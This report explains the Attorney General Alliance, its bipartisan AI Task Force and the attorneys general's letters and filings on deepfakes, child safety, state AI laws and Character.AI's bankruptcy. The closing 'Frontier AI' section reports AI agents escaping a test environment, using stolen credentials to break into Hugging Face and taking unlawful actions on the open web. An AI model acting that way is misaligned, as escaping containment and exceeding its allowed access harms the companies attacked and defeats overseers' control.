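# The Attorney General Alliance and its work on artificial intelligence

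## What is the Attorney General Alliance, and who runs it?

The Attorney General Alliance (AGA) is a bipartisan American nonprofit that connects state attorneys general with one another, federal and foreign officials, and companies. It started as a conference of western states, and most of the country's attorneys general now belong to it. In November 2025 it announced an AI Task Force led by Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. The AGA has no legal powers of its own, but its members can demand a company's documents and take it to court, so AI developers have good reason to follow its meetings.

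### What a state attorney general can do

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state or territory. InfluenceWatch, a directory published by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes the job in its profile *Attorney General Alliance* as representing the jurisdiction in lawsuits, prosecuting some high-level cases, and advising the governor and legislature. Voters elect most attorneys general, though Stateside's *2026 Attorneys General* (2026) lists exceptions such as Alaska, where the governor appoints the attorney general. An elected attorney general does not answer to the governor and may well belong to the other party.

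Consumer protection is the part of an attorney general's job that matters most to AI companies. Every state has a general statute against unfair or deceptive business practices (a UDAP statute), which the attorney general enforces. These statutes aren't limited to particular technologies, so an attorney general can use them against AI companies without waiting for a legislature to pass an AI law. For example, if a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children when it has good reason to think otherwise, an attorney general can treat the advertisement as deceptive. Typically the office first demands documents and asks questions. Then either the company settles, which may involve paying money and making promises about future conduct, or the office sues and asks a judge to order the same things.

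Data privacy is an example of how this works with technology companies. Kelley Drye's *2026 AGA Annual Meeting Wrap-Up* (2026) covers a panel on the subject at the AGA's meeting in Sea Island, Georgia. (Kelley Drye advises companies that deal with attorneys general, and its lawyers write for those companies.) The panelists said that individuals cannot sue under the states' comprehensive privacy laws, which leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers. They also expected settlements under laws against unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP statutes), even in states without a comprehensive privacy law. The inquiries cover much more than a company's privacy notice. "We ask for board minutes," said John Eakins of Delaware, because states want to know what management is doing.

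Attorneys general also work together in multistate cases, where several offices share the investigation and often negotiate as a group. A company that might ignore one small state then has to deal with dozens at once. At Sea Island the panelists estimated that multistate meetings fill 80 to 90 percent of Delaware's privacy calendar. According to the official biographies that accompany PBS Books' *Seeking Common Ground*, a programme made in partnership with the AGA, Nevada's attorney general obtained over $1.1 billion to deal with the state's opioid crisis, while the office's consumer protection bureau recovered over $85 million for consumers. The biographies are flattering and the figures are the office's own, but the gap between them gives some sense of what the largest cases are worth. The biographies also mention bipartisan multistate efforts on generic drug prices, robocalls and the harm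 that social media may do to children. The social media cases are probably the nearest precedent for AI.

Attorneys general have already started to use these tools on AI. Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By the Numbers* describes attorneys general of both parties moving to fill a gap left by the White House's light-touch approach. They wrote joint letters to companies and to Congress about gaps in regulation. Several warned AI companies that they might be breaking existing state laws, and some began to enforce those laws. A multistate letter isn't binding, but companies know that the attorneys general who sign it can open investigations.

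### From the western states to a national body

The Attorney General Alliance (AGA) began as the Conference of Western Attorneys General (CWAG), which is more than four decades old, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The AGA says CWAG was a group of 15 western states and three territories with an interest in Native American law, public lands, natural resources, minerals and energy. By 2019 its network had grown to more than 40 states and territories, and CWAG formed the AGA to handle national and international questions. CWAG still works on western issues, while the AGA has taken up newer ones such as cannabis regulation, sports betting and cybercrime. There are also sister programmes in Mexico and Africa.

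Membership has kept growing. InfluenceWatch recorded a claim of 46 members and associate members in 2022, including Guam, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. In January 2025, Alaska Department of Law's *AG Taylor New Chair of Attorney General Alliance* (2025) put the figure at 51 states and territories. That is 51 of the 56 jurisdictions that could join, which are the fifty states, Washington, D.C., and the five inhabited territories.

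It seems fair to think of CWAG and the AGA as one organisation with two names and two sets of topics, though the AGA describes them as more separate. The AGA's staff page lists a single executive committee, under CWAG's name, and that committee's chairman also chairs the AGA. InfluenceWatch gives the AGA the same federal tax number that a public database of nonprofit filings gives CWAG. The organisation is fairly small, with revenue of about $6.9 million in 2021, up from $3.6 million in 2014.

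The AGA mostly provides its members with meetings. Treg Taylor, then Alaska's attorney general, described it in the January 2025 release as a bipartisan forum where attorneys general share ideas, learn about new issues, build relationships and "foster enforcement" through panels, working groups and social events. Corporate lawyers and industry leaders also attend, and critics of the AGA object mainly to its company sponsorship. AI is one of many subjects covered. The 2026 annual meeting also had sessions on counterfeit drugs, prediction platforms and college sports.

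Joint letters on AI that readers may attribute to the AGA often came through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), a separate and older association. NAAG's members elect its leaders, and in December 2025 they chose William Tong of Connecticut as president for 2026 (NAAG, *Connecticut Attorney General William Tong Elected as President*, 2025). A NAAG president runs a yearly presidential initiative, which closely resembles the chair's initiative at the AGA, a theme that each chair picks. The AGA differs mainly in its western origins, its foreign programmes and the place it gives to business, since it counts "public and private sector partners" as part of the alliance. InfluenceWatch, citing the news site Axios, calls the two bodies competitors.

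They have many people in common, though. Marty Jackley of South Dakota chaired the AGA in 2023 and became NAAG's president-elect for 2026. Raúl Torrez of New Mexico, the AGA's current chair, also sits on NAAG's executive committee. At the AGA's 2024 annual meeting, Oregon's attorney general led a panel about a NAAG initiative. So readers can't tell which body backs a given statement just from the names of the attorneys general involved.

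### The staff

Karen White, the AGA's executive director, runs the organisation from day to day. Tania Maestas is deputy executive director and general counsel, the AGA's own lawyer. The AGA also lists Maestas as the contact for the 2026 chair's initiative, so the role includes some programme work. Jason Isaak is the director of external affairs.

White has been there far longer than any chair, since the chair changes about once a year. According to InfluenceWatch, White started as an intern at CWAG and became meeting planner, then deputy director, before taking the top job, a career that had lasted nearly three decades by 2022. Company lawyers at the Sea Island meeting advised businesses to get to know the staff of attorney general offices, because staff outlast elected officials. The same reasoning applies to the AGA, where White provides continuity.

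White's public remarks on AI have been general. In an interview with Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that defends companies in attorney general investigations, White talked about the AGA's growth and its partnership with PBS. The firm summarised White's comments on AI as a "proactive stance." That fits an organisation that wants to address the subject early, but it reveals little about what White thinks attorneys general should require of AI companies.

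### The chairs

The chair is always a serving attorney general. State AG Report's *Nevada AG Aaron Ford Takes Helm at Attorney General Alliance* reports that Aaron Ford of Nevada, a Democrat, succeeded Jackley, a Republican, for 2024. Taylor, a Republican, followed in January 2025 but did not finish the year. Taylor's resignation as Alaska's attorney general took effect in late August, on the last day of an AGA conference that Taylor was hosting.

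Torrez, a Democrat, then became interim chair. The Attorney General Alliance's *Chair's Initiative* page now lists Torrez as chair, without "interim", and describes Torrez's 2026 initiative on protecting children from online exploitation and human trafficking. The theme fits Torrez's other work, which includes lawsuits against Meta and Snap for enabling online abuse, according to Torrez's profile at the National Association of Attorneys General.

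The AGA had apparently not named a chair for 2027 by early December 2026, which is not very surprising, since Taylor's chairmanship was announced in mid-January. The last four chairs have alternated between the parties, so a Republican would be next if that continues, but four chairs are weak evidence of a pattern.

The November 2026 elections do not force a change in leadership, because New Mexico's voters re-elected Torrez with about 63 percent of the vote. The committee stands to lose its past chairman, Ford, who won the race for governor of Nevada, as CBS News' *Democrat Aaron Ford wins 2026 Nevada governor's race* (2026) reported, and will leave the attorney general's office. The committee's third member is Drew Wrigley of North Dakota, a Republican.

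The 2026 elections change the alliance's membership more. WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, counts 11 new attorneys general taking office in January. Democrats took five offices from Republicans, in Georgia, Iowa, Ohio, Texas and (if the expected result holds) Kansas. That turns a Republican lead of 27 to 24 into a Democratic lead of 29 to 22. Matthew Brown wrote in NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) that the victories could greatly affect which investigations and lawsuits go forward around the country.

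The turnover may matter more to the AGA than how many offices each party holds, because the AGA relies on personal relationships and roughly a fifth of the attorneys general will be new to the job. WilmerHale finds some skepticism about AI in many of them. It also expects the multistate coalitions to shift, with new Democratic-led investigations in states that until recently backed Republican-led ones. Some of the newcomers may be selective about joining multistate action. Georgia's Tanya Miller, for example, has said that joining other Democrats' suits against the Trump administration would depend on whether it helped Georgians. It is unclear how many of the 11 will be active in the AGA.

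### AI on the agenda before the task force

The AGA was discussing AI well before it had an AI task force. Ford's 2024 initiative, "Empowering Consumers through Education," had six parts, including AI education, financial literacy and awareness of cyber threats. The AI part was meant to help the public understand the technology and included no requests to the companies that make it.

By that summer, AI was a regular topic at the alliance's meetings. *2024 AGA Annual Meeting Wrap-Up* (Singer, Stempson and Chun, 2024) lists the topics of the June meeting, with "(again)" after AI. New Hampshire's John Formella opened with a conversation in which technology platforms argued for open access to AI and discussed fighting child sexual abuse material. Alan Wilson of South Carolina led a panel on lawyers' own use of AI, where some speakers suggested that using it too little might breach a lawyer's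 ethical duties. Virginia's Jason Miyares asked whether regulating AI would solve the problems people worry about. Panelists in a separate session on children discussed how to prevent computer-generated abuse images.

Ford, a Democrat, and Wilson, a Republican, also appeared together in *Seeking Common Ground: Artificial Intelligence*, which PBS Books presented with the AGA and the Bipartisanship Leadership Project. The business journalist Michal Lev-Ram hosted. Ford argued for public education, and Wilson for protecting children from AI-generated exploitation. They also discussed deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, and the difficulty of acting against them without violating free speech. Both agreed that laws need updating. Child safety is the easiest issue for the parties to agree on, and a programme about bipartisanship was likely to focus on it. The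 conversation is therefore weaker evidence of agreement on harder issues, such as who should be liable when an AI system causes damage.

Taylor's 2025 initiative was about cybersecurity, including AI. It led to the August conference in Girdwood, Alaska, which *Spotlight on the 2025 AGA Chair's Initiative* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) described shortly afterwards. Speakers treated deepfakes as an emerging threat that called for shared information and joint education campaigns. The responsible development and regulation of AI was a prominent topic, and panelists asked for transparency and accountability. A recurring theme was "using AI to fight AI," which meant using the technology against people who misuse it.

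Some participants at Girdwood also complained that privacy and data breach laws differ from state to state. They said the differences made compliance costly and could hold back innovation, and they wanted more uniform rules that reward companies for good-faith efforts. The same complaint could apply to AI, since each state can write its own AI rules too. Less than three months after the conference, the AGA announced the task force.

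## Who leads the AI Task Force, and how does it work?

Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, co-chair the AI Task Force, which the AGA hosts. Both were in their first year as attorney general when they launched it. They want it to develop basic protections that AI companies should adopt, and to give attorneys general a regular place to discuss new problems. Companies don't have to adopt the protections. The task force matters mainly because its members can sue companies, alone or together.

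### The co-chairs

Jackson took office on January 1, 2025, after two years in the US House of Representatives and more than eight in the state senate. Brown took office five days later, having earlier served in the Utah House of Representatives, worked for Senator Mike Lee and chaired the state's Republican Party. Both co-chairs have four-year terms that run until January 2029, so neither was on the ballot in 2026. That could give the task force steadier leadership than the AGA, which changes its chair every year. *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations* (Eastwood, 2026), a local radio report, still described Jackson as co-leading the task force in late September 2026.

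Jackson became well known while in Congress for political videos on TikTok, and he still makes them. *As Jeff Jackson battles Trump*, a profile on the news site NC Newsline (Kingdollar, 2026), describes a May 2025 video about the messaging app WeChat and money laundering in the fentanyl trade. In the video, Jackson spoke of asking attorneys general in both parties to join in confronting the company. The task force takes much the same approach to AI.

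Republicans in North Carolina are less convinced that Jackson is bipartisan. Matt Mercer, a spokesman for the state party, told Kingdollar there was little evidence of it. In March 2025 the state senate passed a bill that would require the attorney general to get the legislature's approval before challenging a president's executive order in court. The state house had not passed it by January 2026. Such a law could affect Jackson's work on AI, because President Trump has used an executive order to try to hold back state AI laws. Still, Jackson's office joined only 18 lawsuits against the Trump administration in 2025, while some Democratic attorneys general joined more than 60. That restraint probably makes it easier for Republican attorneys general to work with Jackson.

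### Why each co-chair wants a task force

Before the launch, Jackson told Duffy for the CNN story *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers on AI safety* that Congress had "left a vacuum" which attorneys general should try to fill. Jackson said Congress had done nothing about social media or internet privacy, even for children, and had come close to stopping the states from acting on AI. Jackson expects this to continue, and told Kingdollar that waiting for Congress is much riskier than having a patchwork of state rules.

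Jackson would still welcome a federal law. The day after Trump signed the executive order in December 2025, Jackson said in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Statement on AI Executive Order* (2025) that Congress should pass a national framework if it wants one. He said the order "gets the sequence backward" because it tries to block state protections now in the hope that Congress will act later.

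Brown talks more about freedom. "Freedom means being free from manipulation or exploitation by powerful technologies," Brown said in the Utah Attorney General's launch announcement. American conservatives often cite freedom to argue against regulating business, but Brown cites it to argue for protecting people from what businesses build. Brown also wants to prevent abuses of AI, a more ambitious aim than suing over them afterwards.

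Brown's other argument, quoted by Kingdollar, draws on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Brown called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said they are faster and more nimble.

Both reasons support the task force today, but a strong AI law from Congress would weaken Jackson's by filling some of the vacuum. Brown could still argue that states act faster and should be free to experiment. However, states work as laboratories when they try different rules and compare the results, and the task force wants one set of safeguards for everyone. This is a small problem while the safeguards are voluntary, because any state can still pass a stricter or looser law.

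### The launch and the three jobs

Jackson and Brown announced the task force on Thursday, November 13, 2025, the date on the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025). The Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, also reported that Brown spoke on Thursday.

Two other dates in circulation are wrong. Duffy put the announcement on a Monday. The other comes from the trade news site PYMNTS, which published nearly the same article under two dates. *State AGs Form Bipartisan Task Force To Support Guardrails Around AI* (2025), dated November 21, correctly said the launch had happened "last week". The copy dated April 30, 2026 still says "last week", so it seems to describe a launch in April.

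The official releases give the task force three jobs:

- It is to work with law enforcement, experts and other interested parties to identify emerging AI issues, so that attorneys general know enough to protect the public.
- It is to develop basic safeguards that AI developers should follow, especially to protect children.
- It is to create a standing forum where attorneys general can follow developments in AI and coordinate their responses.

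Developing safeguards is the hardest of these jobs. It is also the easiest for outsiders to check, because it should produce a text that anyone can compare with what companies do. Attorneys general can learn about AI and coordinate with one another in private, so the public may see little of that work even if it goes well.

### The company partners

OpenAI and Microsoft joined the task force at its launch. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in the release that attorneys general have a key role in making sure AI earns people's trust. Kia Floyd, Microsoft's general manager of state government affairs, praised the co-chairs and spoke of promoting both innovation and consumer protection. Neither company committed to a specific safeguard in these statements. The subheading of the North Carolina Department of Justice's release also mentions "other leaders in AI industry," but the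 release doesn't name them. According to Duffy, the co-chairs expected more states and AI companies to join.

OpenAI and Microsoft may find it hard to agree on what counts as a basic safeguard. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's investments in child safety would let it treat adults like adults, including by allowing erotic conversations for users who had verified their age. Soon afterwards, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told CNN that Microsoft would not allow sexual or romantic conversations, even for adults. He wanted an AI that parents would trust their children to use, without a separate version for young people.

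A rule that chatbots must not have sexual conversations with children would suit both Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft could meet it without checking anyone's age, but Altman's approach depends on telling adults and children apart, so a safeguard for OpenAI would have to cover how well its age checks work. If the task force only asks for what every partner already does, its safeguards will change little.

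### How the task force is meant to work

According to the launch releases, the AGA facilitates the task force. The AGA's deputy director, Tania Maestas, led the states' discussion at the first meeting. Bringing people together is the AGA's usual work, and its role here means the co-chairs don't need to build an organisation of their own.

Companies and outside experts then supply information. An AI developer knows things about its product that an attorney general's office would struggle to find out alone, such as how often its age checks fail. The attorneys general hear from people whom AI products have harmed. Each side can learn from the other before a lawsuit gives both more reason to be guarded.

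Next, the task force is supposed to turn what it has learned into safeguards. The launch releases don't specify how it will do this, whether the companies get a vote, or what happens if some attorneys general disagree. These details matter because companies that help write their own rules could weaken them, and critics already see a conflict of interest in the AGA's corporate funding.

The safeguards will "technically be voluntary," as Duffy put it, but they could still acquire some legal force. For example, an attorney general could sue a company for falsely advertising that its chatbot followed them. The safeguards could also spread through contracts. In *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies that buy AI tools to check whether their suppliers' terms and certifications fit the emerging expectations.

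The attorneys general also learn one another's concerns, which makes it easier to act together. If a chatbot harms children in several states, offices that have already discussed the product can start a joint investigation sooner. Jackson told Duffy that this makes the effort different from "a group of think tanks coming together" to write principles. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that companies may face more coordinated state enforcement, and Kelley Drye, another firm that advises companies, expected states to look for creative ways to use their existing consumer protection powers against AI companies.

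OpenAI and Microsoft are advising officials who may later investigate them. That possibility gives the companies reason to cooperate, but also to be careful about what they disclose. The releases offer companies no immunity in return for joining.

The task force has very little power. It can't pass laws, fine companies, demand their documents or order them to withdraw a product. It can't force a company to join or an attorney general to take part in a lawsuit, and attorneys general don't need its permission to investigate or sue. It also can't protect state AI laws if Congress decides to override them.

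### The first meeting

The task force first met on January 14, 2026. Kingdollar reported that dozens of attorneys general attended, and the North Carolina Department of Justice streamed the meeting online. "We are stronger when we speak with one voice," Jackson told them.

The law firm Orrick (2026) gives the fullest account in its January update on state attorneys general. Jackson called AI "the issue of our time" and cited benefits such as medical advances and risks such as deepfakes and robocalls (automated phone calls). Brown said that AI has high rewards and high risks. Brown added that attorneys general can often act faster than legislatures and may sometimes have to go to court.

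In the discussion Maestas led, the participating states raised child safety, deepfake pornography, privacy, security and confidentiality. They also thought AI could improve work and create business opportunities if companies deploy it responsibly. Orrick describes no contribution from OpenAI or Microsoft, so the companies' role is unclear.

The co-chairs then took questions from journalists. Both named deepfake pornography, the effect of chatbots on children, and the accountability of large technology companies for harmful content as priorities. They were also seriously concerned about how deepfakes of candidates could affect elections. The attorneys general said that federal efforts to override state AI laws raise constitutional problems. They also said that their own offices are using AI more and are still developing policies for it.

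In an interview with Kingdollar published the following week, Jackson named voice cloning (using AI to imitate a particular person's voice), deepfakes and AI robocalls as hazards to focus on. Jackson had warned in a joint video for the launch, described by the Deseret News, that criminals could use these techniques to trick people into handing over money or private information. For example, a robocall could use a relative's cloned voice to ask urgently for money.

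Attorneys general already know how to deal with fraud, so these hazards are a sensible place to start. Jackson's office had won a court order fining an AI voice provider $5 million for enabling robocalls. The hazards are also narrower than the task force's mandate, which covers any emerging issue with AI. According to accounts of the January meeting, attorneys general worried mostly about fraud, sexual images, privacy and children. In September 2026, Jackson joined 25 other attorneys general in a letter to Congress about larger dangers, including threats to critical infrastructure and national security. That letter came from a separate coalition, so it doesn't show that the task force has widened its agenda.

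### Since January 2026

Orrick reported that the task force planned to hold more meetings, but as of early December 2026, the AGA and the co-chairs appear not to have announced a second meeting, named more company partners or listed the attorneys general who belong. In May 2026, the AGA's official web page, *AI Task Force*, named the co-chairs and repeated the three jobs but listed no safeguards or meeting dates. Kelley Drye's account of the AGA's 2026 annual meeting mentioned AI only briefly and did not mention the task force.

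The task force may well have met in private. Attorneys general have good reason to keep discussions of possible investigations confidential, and companies may speak more freely without an audience. Keeping the membership secret would be harder to explain. Without a list, outsiders can't tell whether the dozens of attorneys general who attended in January have joined or were only listening.

Washington State also has an AI Task Force. The state Attorney General's office named the appointees and announced plans for several meetings a year and policy recommendations in 2026. The task force was to include labour organisations and civil liberties groups as well as industry, whereas the AGA's task force has named only two partners, both companies.

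The AGA's task force is easy to confuse with Washington State's. Crowell & Moring told companies that they could send comments to the AGA's task force, or attend its meetings, by writing to an email address that belongs to Washington's. Two federal bodies also have similar names or roles. One is the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, set up in January 2026. In the memorandum announcing it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the department complains of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes," so its outlook is nearly the opposite of Jackson's. The other is the White House's "Super Intelligence Force," which Trump announced in October 2026. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

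## What positions and agreements have come out of the work?

The AI Task Force does not appear to have published any safeguards, and no AI company is known to have signed an agreement with it. Attorneys general have, however, signed a series of joint letters and court filings on AI, most of which include Jackson, Brown or both. None of these appears to have come from the AGA. NAAG sent or announced several, and groups of attorneys general seem to have organised most of the rest themselves. The letters are still the best available guide to what the task force might ask for, because many of the same people would have to agree on it.

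| Date | Addressee and subject | Signatories | Organiser | Jackson | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2025 | Congress, on a ten-year moratorium | 39 | Not confirmed | Yes | Not confirmed |
| August 25, 2025 | AI companies, on chatbots and children | 44 | NAAG | Yes | Not confirmed |
| August 26, 2025 | Search and payment companies, on deepfakes | 47 | Six co-sponsors, through NAAG | Yes | Yes, co-sponsor |
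| November 25, 2025 | Congress, on state AI laws | 36 | Four leaders, through NAAG | Yes, co-leader | Yes, co-leader |
| December 2025 | 13 AI companies, on harmful chatbots | 42 | Ad hoc coalition | Probably not | Not confirmed |
| January 23, 2026 | xAI, on Grok's sexual images | 35 | Ad hoc coalition | Yes, co-leader | Yes, co-leader |
| September 2026 | Congress, on frontier AI | 26 | Ad hoc coalition | Yes | No |
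| November 20, 2026 | Bankruptcy court, on Character.AI's data | 42 | Ad hoc coalition | Yes | Yes |

### Letters, pledges and settlements

A multistate letter binds nobody, so its force depends on what the signatories might do next.

The task force's safeguards would be voluntary pledges by companies. A company can later withdraw its pledge, and an attorney general usually can't enforce it directly, except by suing over false advertising.

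A settlement is a binding agreement that a company signs to end an investigation or lawsuit, and a judge often turns its terms into a court order. If the company breaks the terms, the state can go back to court without having to prove its original case. In an example from outside AI, Law360 reports that 55 attorneys general signed a $7.4 billion settlement with the opioid maker Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family in June 2025. It resolved a six-year lawsuit, and a bankruptcy judge approved it only after the Supreme Court had rejected an earlier version.

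The task force has produced nothing like this for AI. A settlement is more likely to come from a lawsuit such as Kentucky's over AI chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the private law firm representing Kentucky also played a leading role in the opioid and social media cases.

### Deepfakes

Both co-chairs had addressed sexual deepfakes before they launched the task force. On August 26, 2025, 47 attorneys general sent two letters about computer-generated nonconsensual intimate imagery, one to search companies, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and the other to payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. The National Association of Attorneys General announced the letters and listed Brown as a co-sponsor and North Carolina among the states that joined. Vermont's Charity Clark wrote the letters, according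 to the Utah Attorney General's Office.

The attorneys general asked the companies to explain what they were already doing and to commit to doing more. Search engines already limit results for searches such as "how to build a bomb," and the attorneys general asked for similar measures for searches such as "undress apps." They asked the payment companies to stop serving sellers once they learned of a connection to deepfake tools or content. This approach makes sense because the people who run such tools may be anonymous or abroad, while Google and Visa are easy to find. The companies don't appear to have published replies. Microsoft received its letter 11 weeks before it joined the task force.

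The letter to xAI concerned images that the company's own chatbot, Grok, had made. xAI also owns the social media platform X, and for several weeks Grok let users alter pictures of real people and post the results publicly. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Grok generated and posted 4.4 million images in nine days. At least 41 percent, or about 200,000 a day, were sexualised images of women. That figure may include images of women who consented or who do not exist.

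On January 23, 2026, 35 attorneys general asked xAI to explain how it would:

- make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual sexual images;
- eliminate the images it had already produced;
- take action against the users who had generated them;
- let X users control whether Grok can edit their content.

Jackson's office described the letter as his, but Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* names Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania as its leaders. The task force had first met nine days earlier, but his office's release mentions it only as background. According to Kelley Drye, the attorneys general said xAI had designed some of this behaviour as "a feature, not a bug," for example by developing its models to include explicit content. If they could prove that in court, xAI would find it harder to put all the blame on its users.

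xAI had already made some changes in the week before the letter, and these seemed to have reduced the number of sexualised images. The letter therefore can't take credit for them. The attorneys general wanted assurance that the changes worked and that xAI would remove images when people asked. Removal on request became a legal duty in May 2026, when that part of the federal Take It Down Act became enforceable. The duty to remove images doesn't require xAI to stop Grok from making them, so the first demand still depended on xAI's cooperation or on other laws.

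### Children and chatbots

The day before the deepfake letters, the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) wrote to major AI companies about child safety on behalf of 44 attorneys general. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) lists Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, a Republican, among the coalition's leaders. Jackson's office later said Jackson had demanded safeguards from Apple, Microsoft, Meta and others against "predatory" AI assistants and chatbots that have inappropriate conversations with children.

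In a more specific letter in December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked 13 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the effort and wanted commitments by January 16, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. It is unclear whether any company met that deadline. Jackson probably didn't sign, because the North Carolina release of January 2026 lists his earlier work on AI but not this letter.

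The deadline fell two days after the task force's first meeting, so OpenAI and Microsoft were advising attorneys general through the task force while facing demands from many attorneys general. The December demands would make a reasonable first draft of the task force's safeguards.

The states have gone further with Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to chatbot characters. Several states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to sell its assets, including users' conversations.

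Forty attorneys general filed a notice on October 14 asking for privacy and safety protections in any sale during Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), one of their concerns was that a buyer could reverse the limits on children's access, because the company had adopted them voluntarily. Any voluntary safeguards from the task force would have the same weakness.

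The court then ordered an independent privacy expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, to review any sale of user data. Nguyen announced the order for Oregon's attorney general on November 18 in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The order is probably the most concrete result of any action in the table, though the states don't deserve all the credit, because an office of the federal Justice Department had also said the case needed an ombudsman, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

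On November 20, attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected to the sale itself. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* includes both North Carolina and Utah but not New Mexico, whose attorney general chairs the AGA. The article also quotes Maryland Attorney General Anthony Brown.

The sale of Character.AI's assets would include chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general argue that the company is breaking the promises it made when it collected the data, and that privacy laws still apply in bankruptcy.

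The only known bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million, which is less than 50 cents per US account even with the app included. Its backers incorporated it one day before Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge accepted that choice on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

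Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to collect the data. Jones accepts that there is a case for selling quickly, because the assets may lose value during a delay. The company had scheduled the auction for December 1. As of December 2, Bot Mutiny had found no report of whether the auction took place and no ruling on the sale.

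### Who should regulate AI?

Attorneys general can't enforce state AI laws that Congress blocks, so they have also lobbied Congress to leave those laws in place. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Attorney General Jackson had already joined a letter opposing the moratorium, sent on May 16 by a bipartisan coalition of 39 attorneys general, according to Port City Daily's *AG Jackson cites deepfakes, rental price fixing*.

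Port City Daily also reports that the moratorium might have affected much more than chatbots. North Carolina and other states were suing RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, for allegedly helping them raise rents together. Jackson's office was reviewing whether the moratorium could affect the case. A trade group that represents RealPage and several of the landlords had reported lobbying on the moratorium.

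The moratorium failed that summer, but by November some members of Congress were reportedly considering adding a similar ban to a military funding bill. On November 25, 2025, 12 days after the task force launched, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. Jackson and Brown led the letter with John Formella of New Hampshire and Letitia James of New York, and NAAG announced it. This is the clearest case of the co-chairs acting together on a question that divides Republicans.

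The states' case begins with the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) lists state laws against AI-driven voter misinformation, robocall scams and algorithmic price manipulation, all of which a federal ban could put at risk. The attorneys general said they would work with Congress on meaningful federal standards, but they objected to losing the state laws before those standards existed.

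President Trump took the opposite view in an executive order he signed on December 11, 2025. According to Mondaq, the order is based on the idea that a patchwork of state rules holds back innovation, and it aims to cut compliance costs, especially for start-ups. This argument has some merit, because a developer usually offers the same model in every state and so may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. One legislature can then set policy for people who never voted for it. A large company can also afford lawyers to study 50 sets of rules more easily than a start-up can.

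The argument for one national rule is strongest for how developers build and test their models, since a company can't easily build a different model for each state. It is weaker for fraud or sexual images, where a state is mostly punishing people who harm its residents. The argument also depends on there being a national rule. A moratorium without one would leave companies with fewer rules, a different policy that would have to be justified separately.

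The executive order can't repeal state laws by itself. It directed the Justice Department to set up the litigation unit that challenges them, and judges will decide whether those challenges succeed.

### Frontier AI

The letter of September 2026 dealt with frontier AI, the most advanced AI systems. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break in. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had also got onto the open web and taken dangerous and unlawful actions, according to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office.

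The 26 attorneys general who signed the letter blamed the way companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalises it for failing, which can teach the model to take reckless steps to finish a task. The attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks. They wanted the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings, and they wanted experienced people who don't have to maximise profit to make safety decisions. They also asked for international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

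Finally, they demanded that Congress leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal rules too. Federal law would then set a minimum that states could exceed. The country would have national testing standards, but companies could still face different rules in different states instead of the single set that supporters of preemption want.

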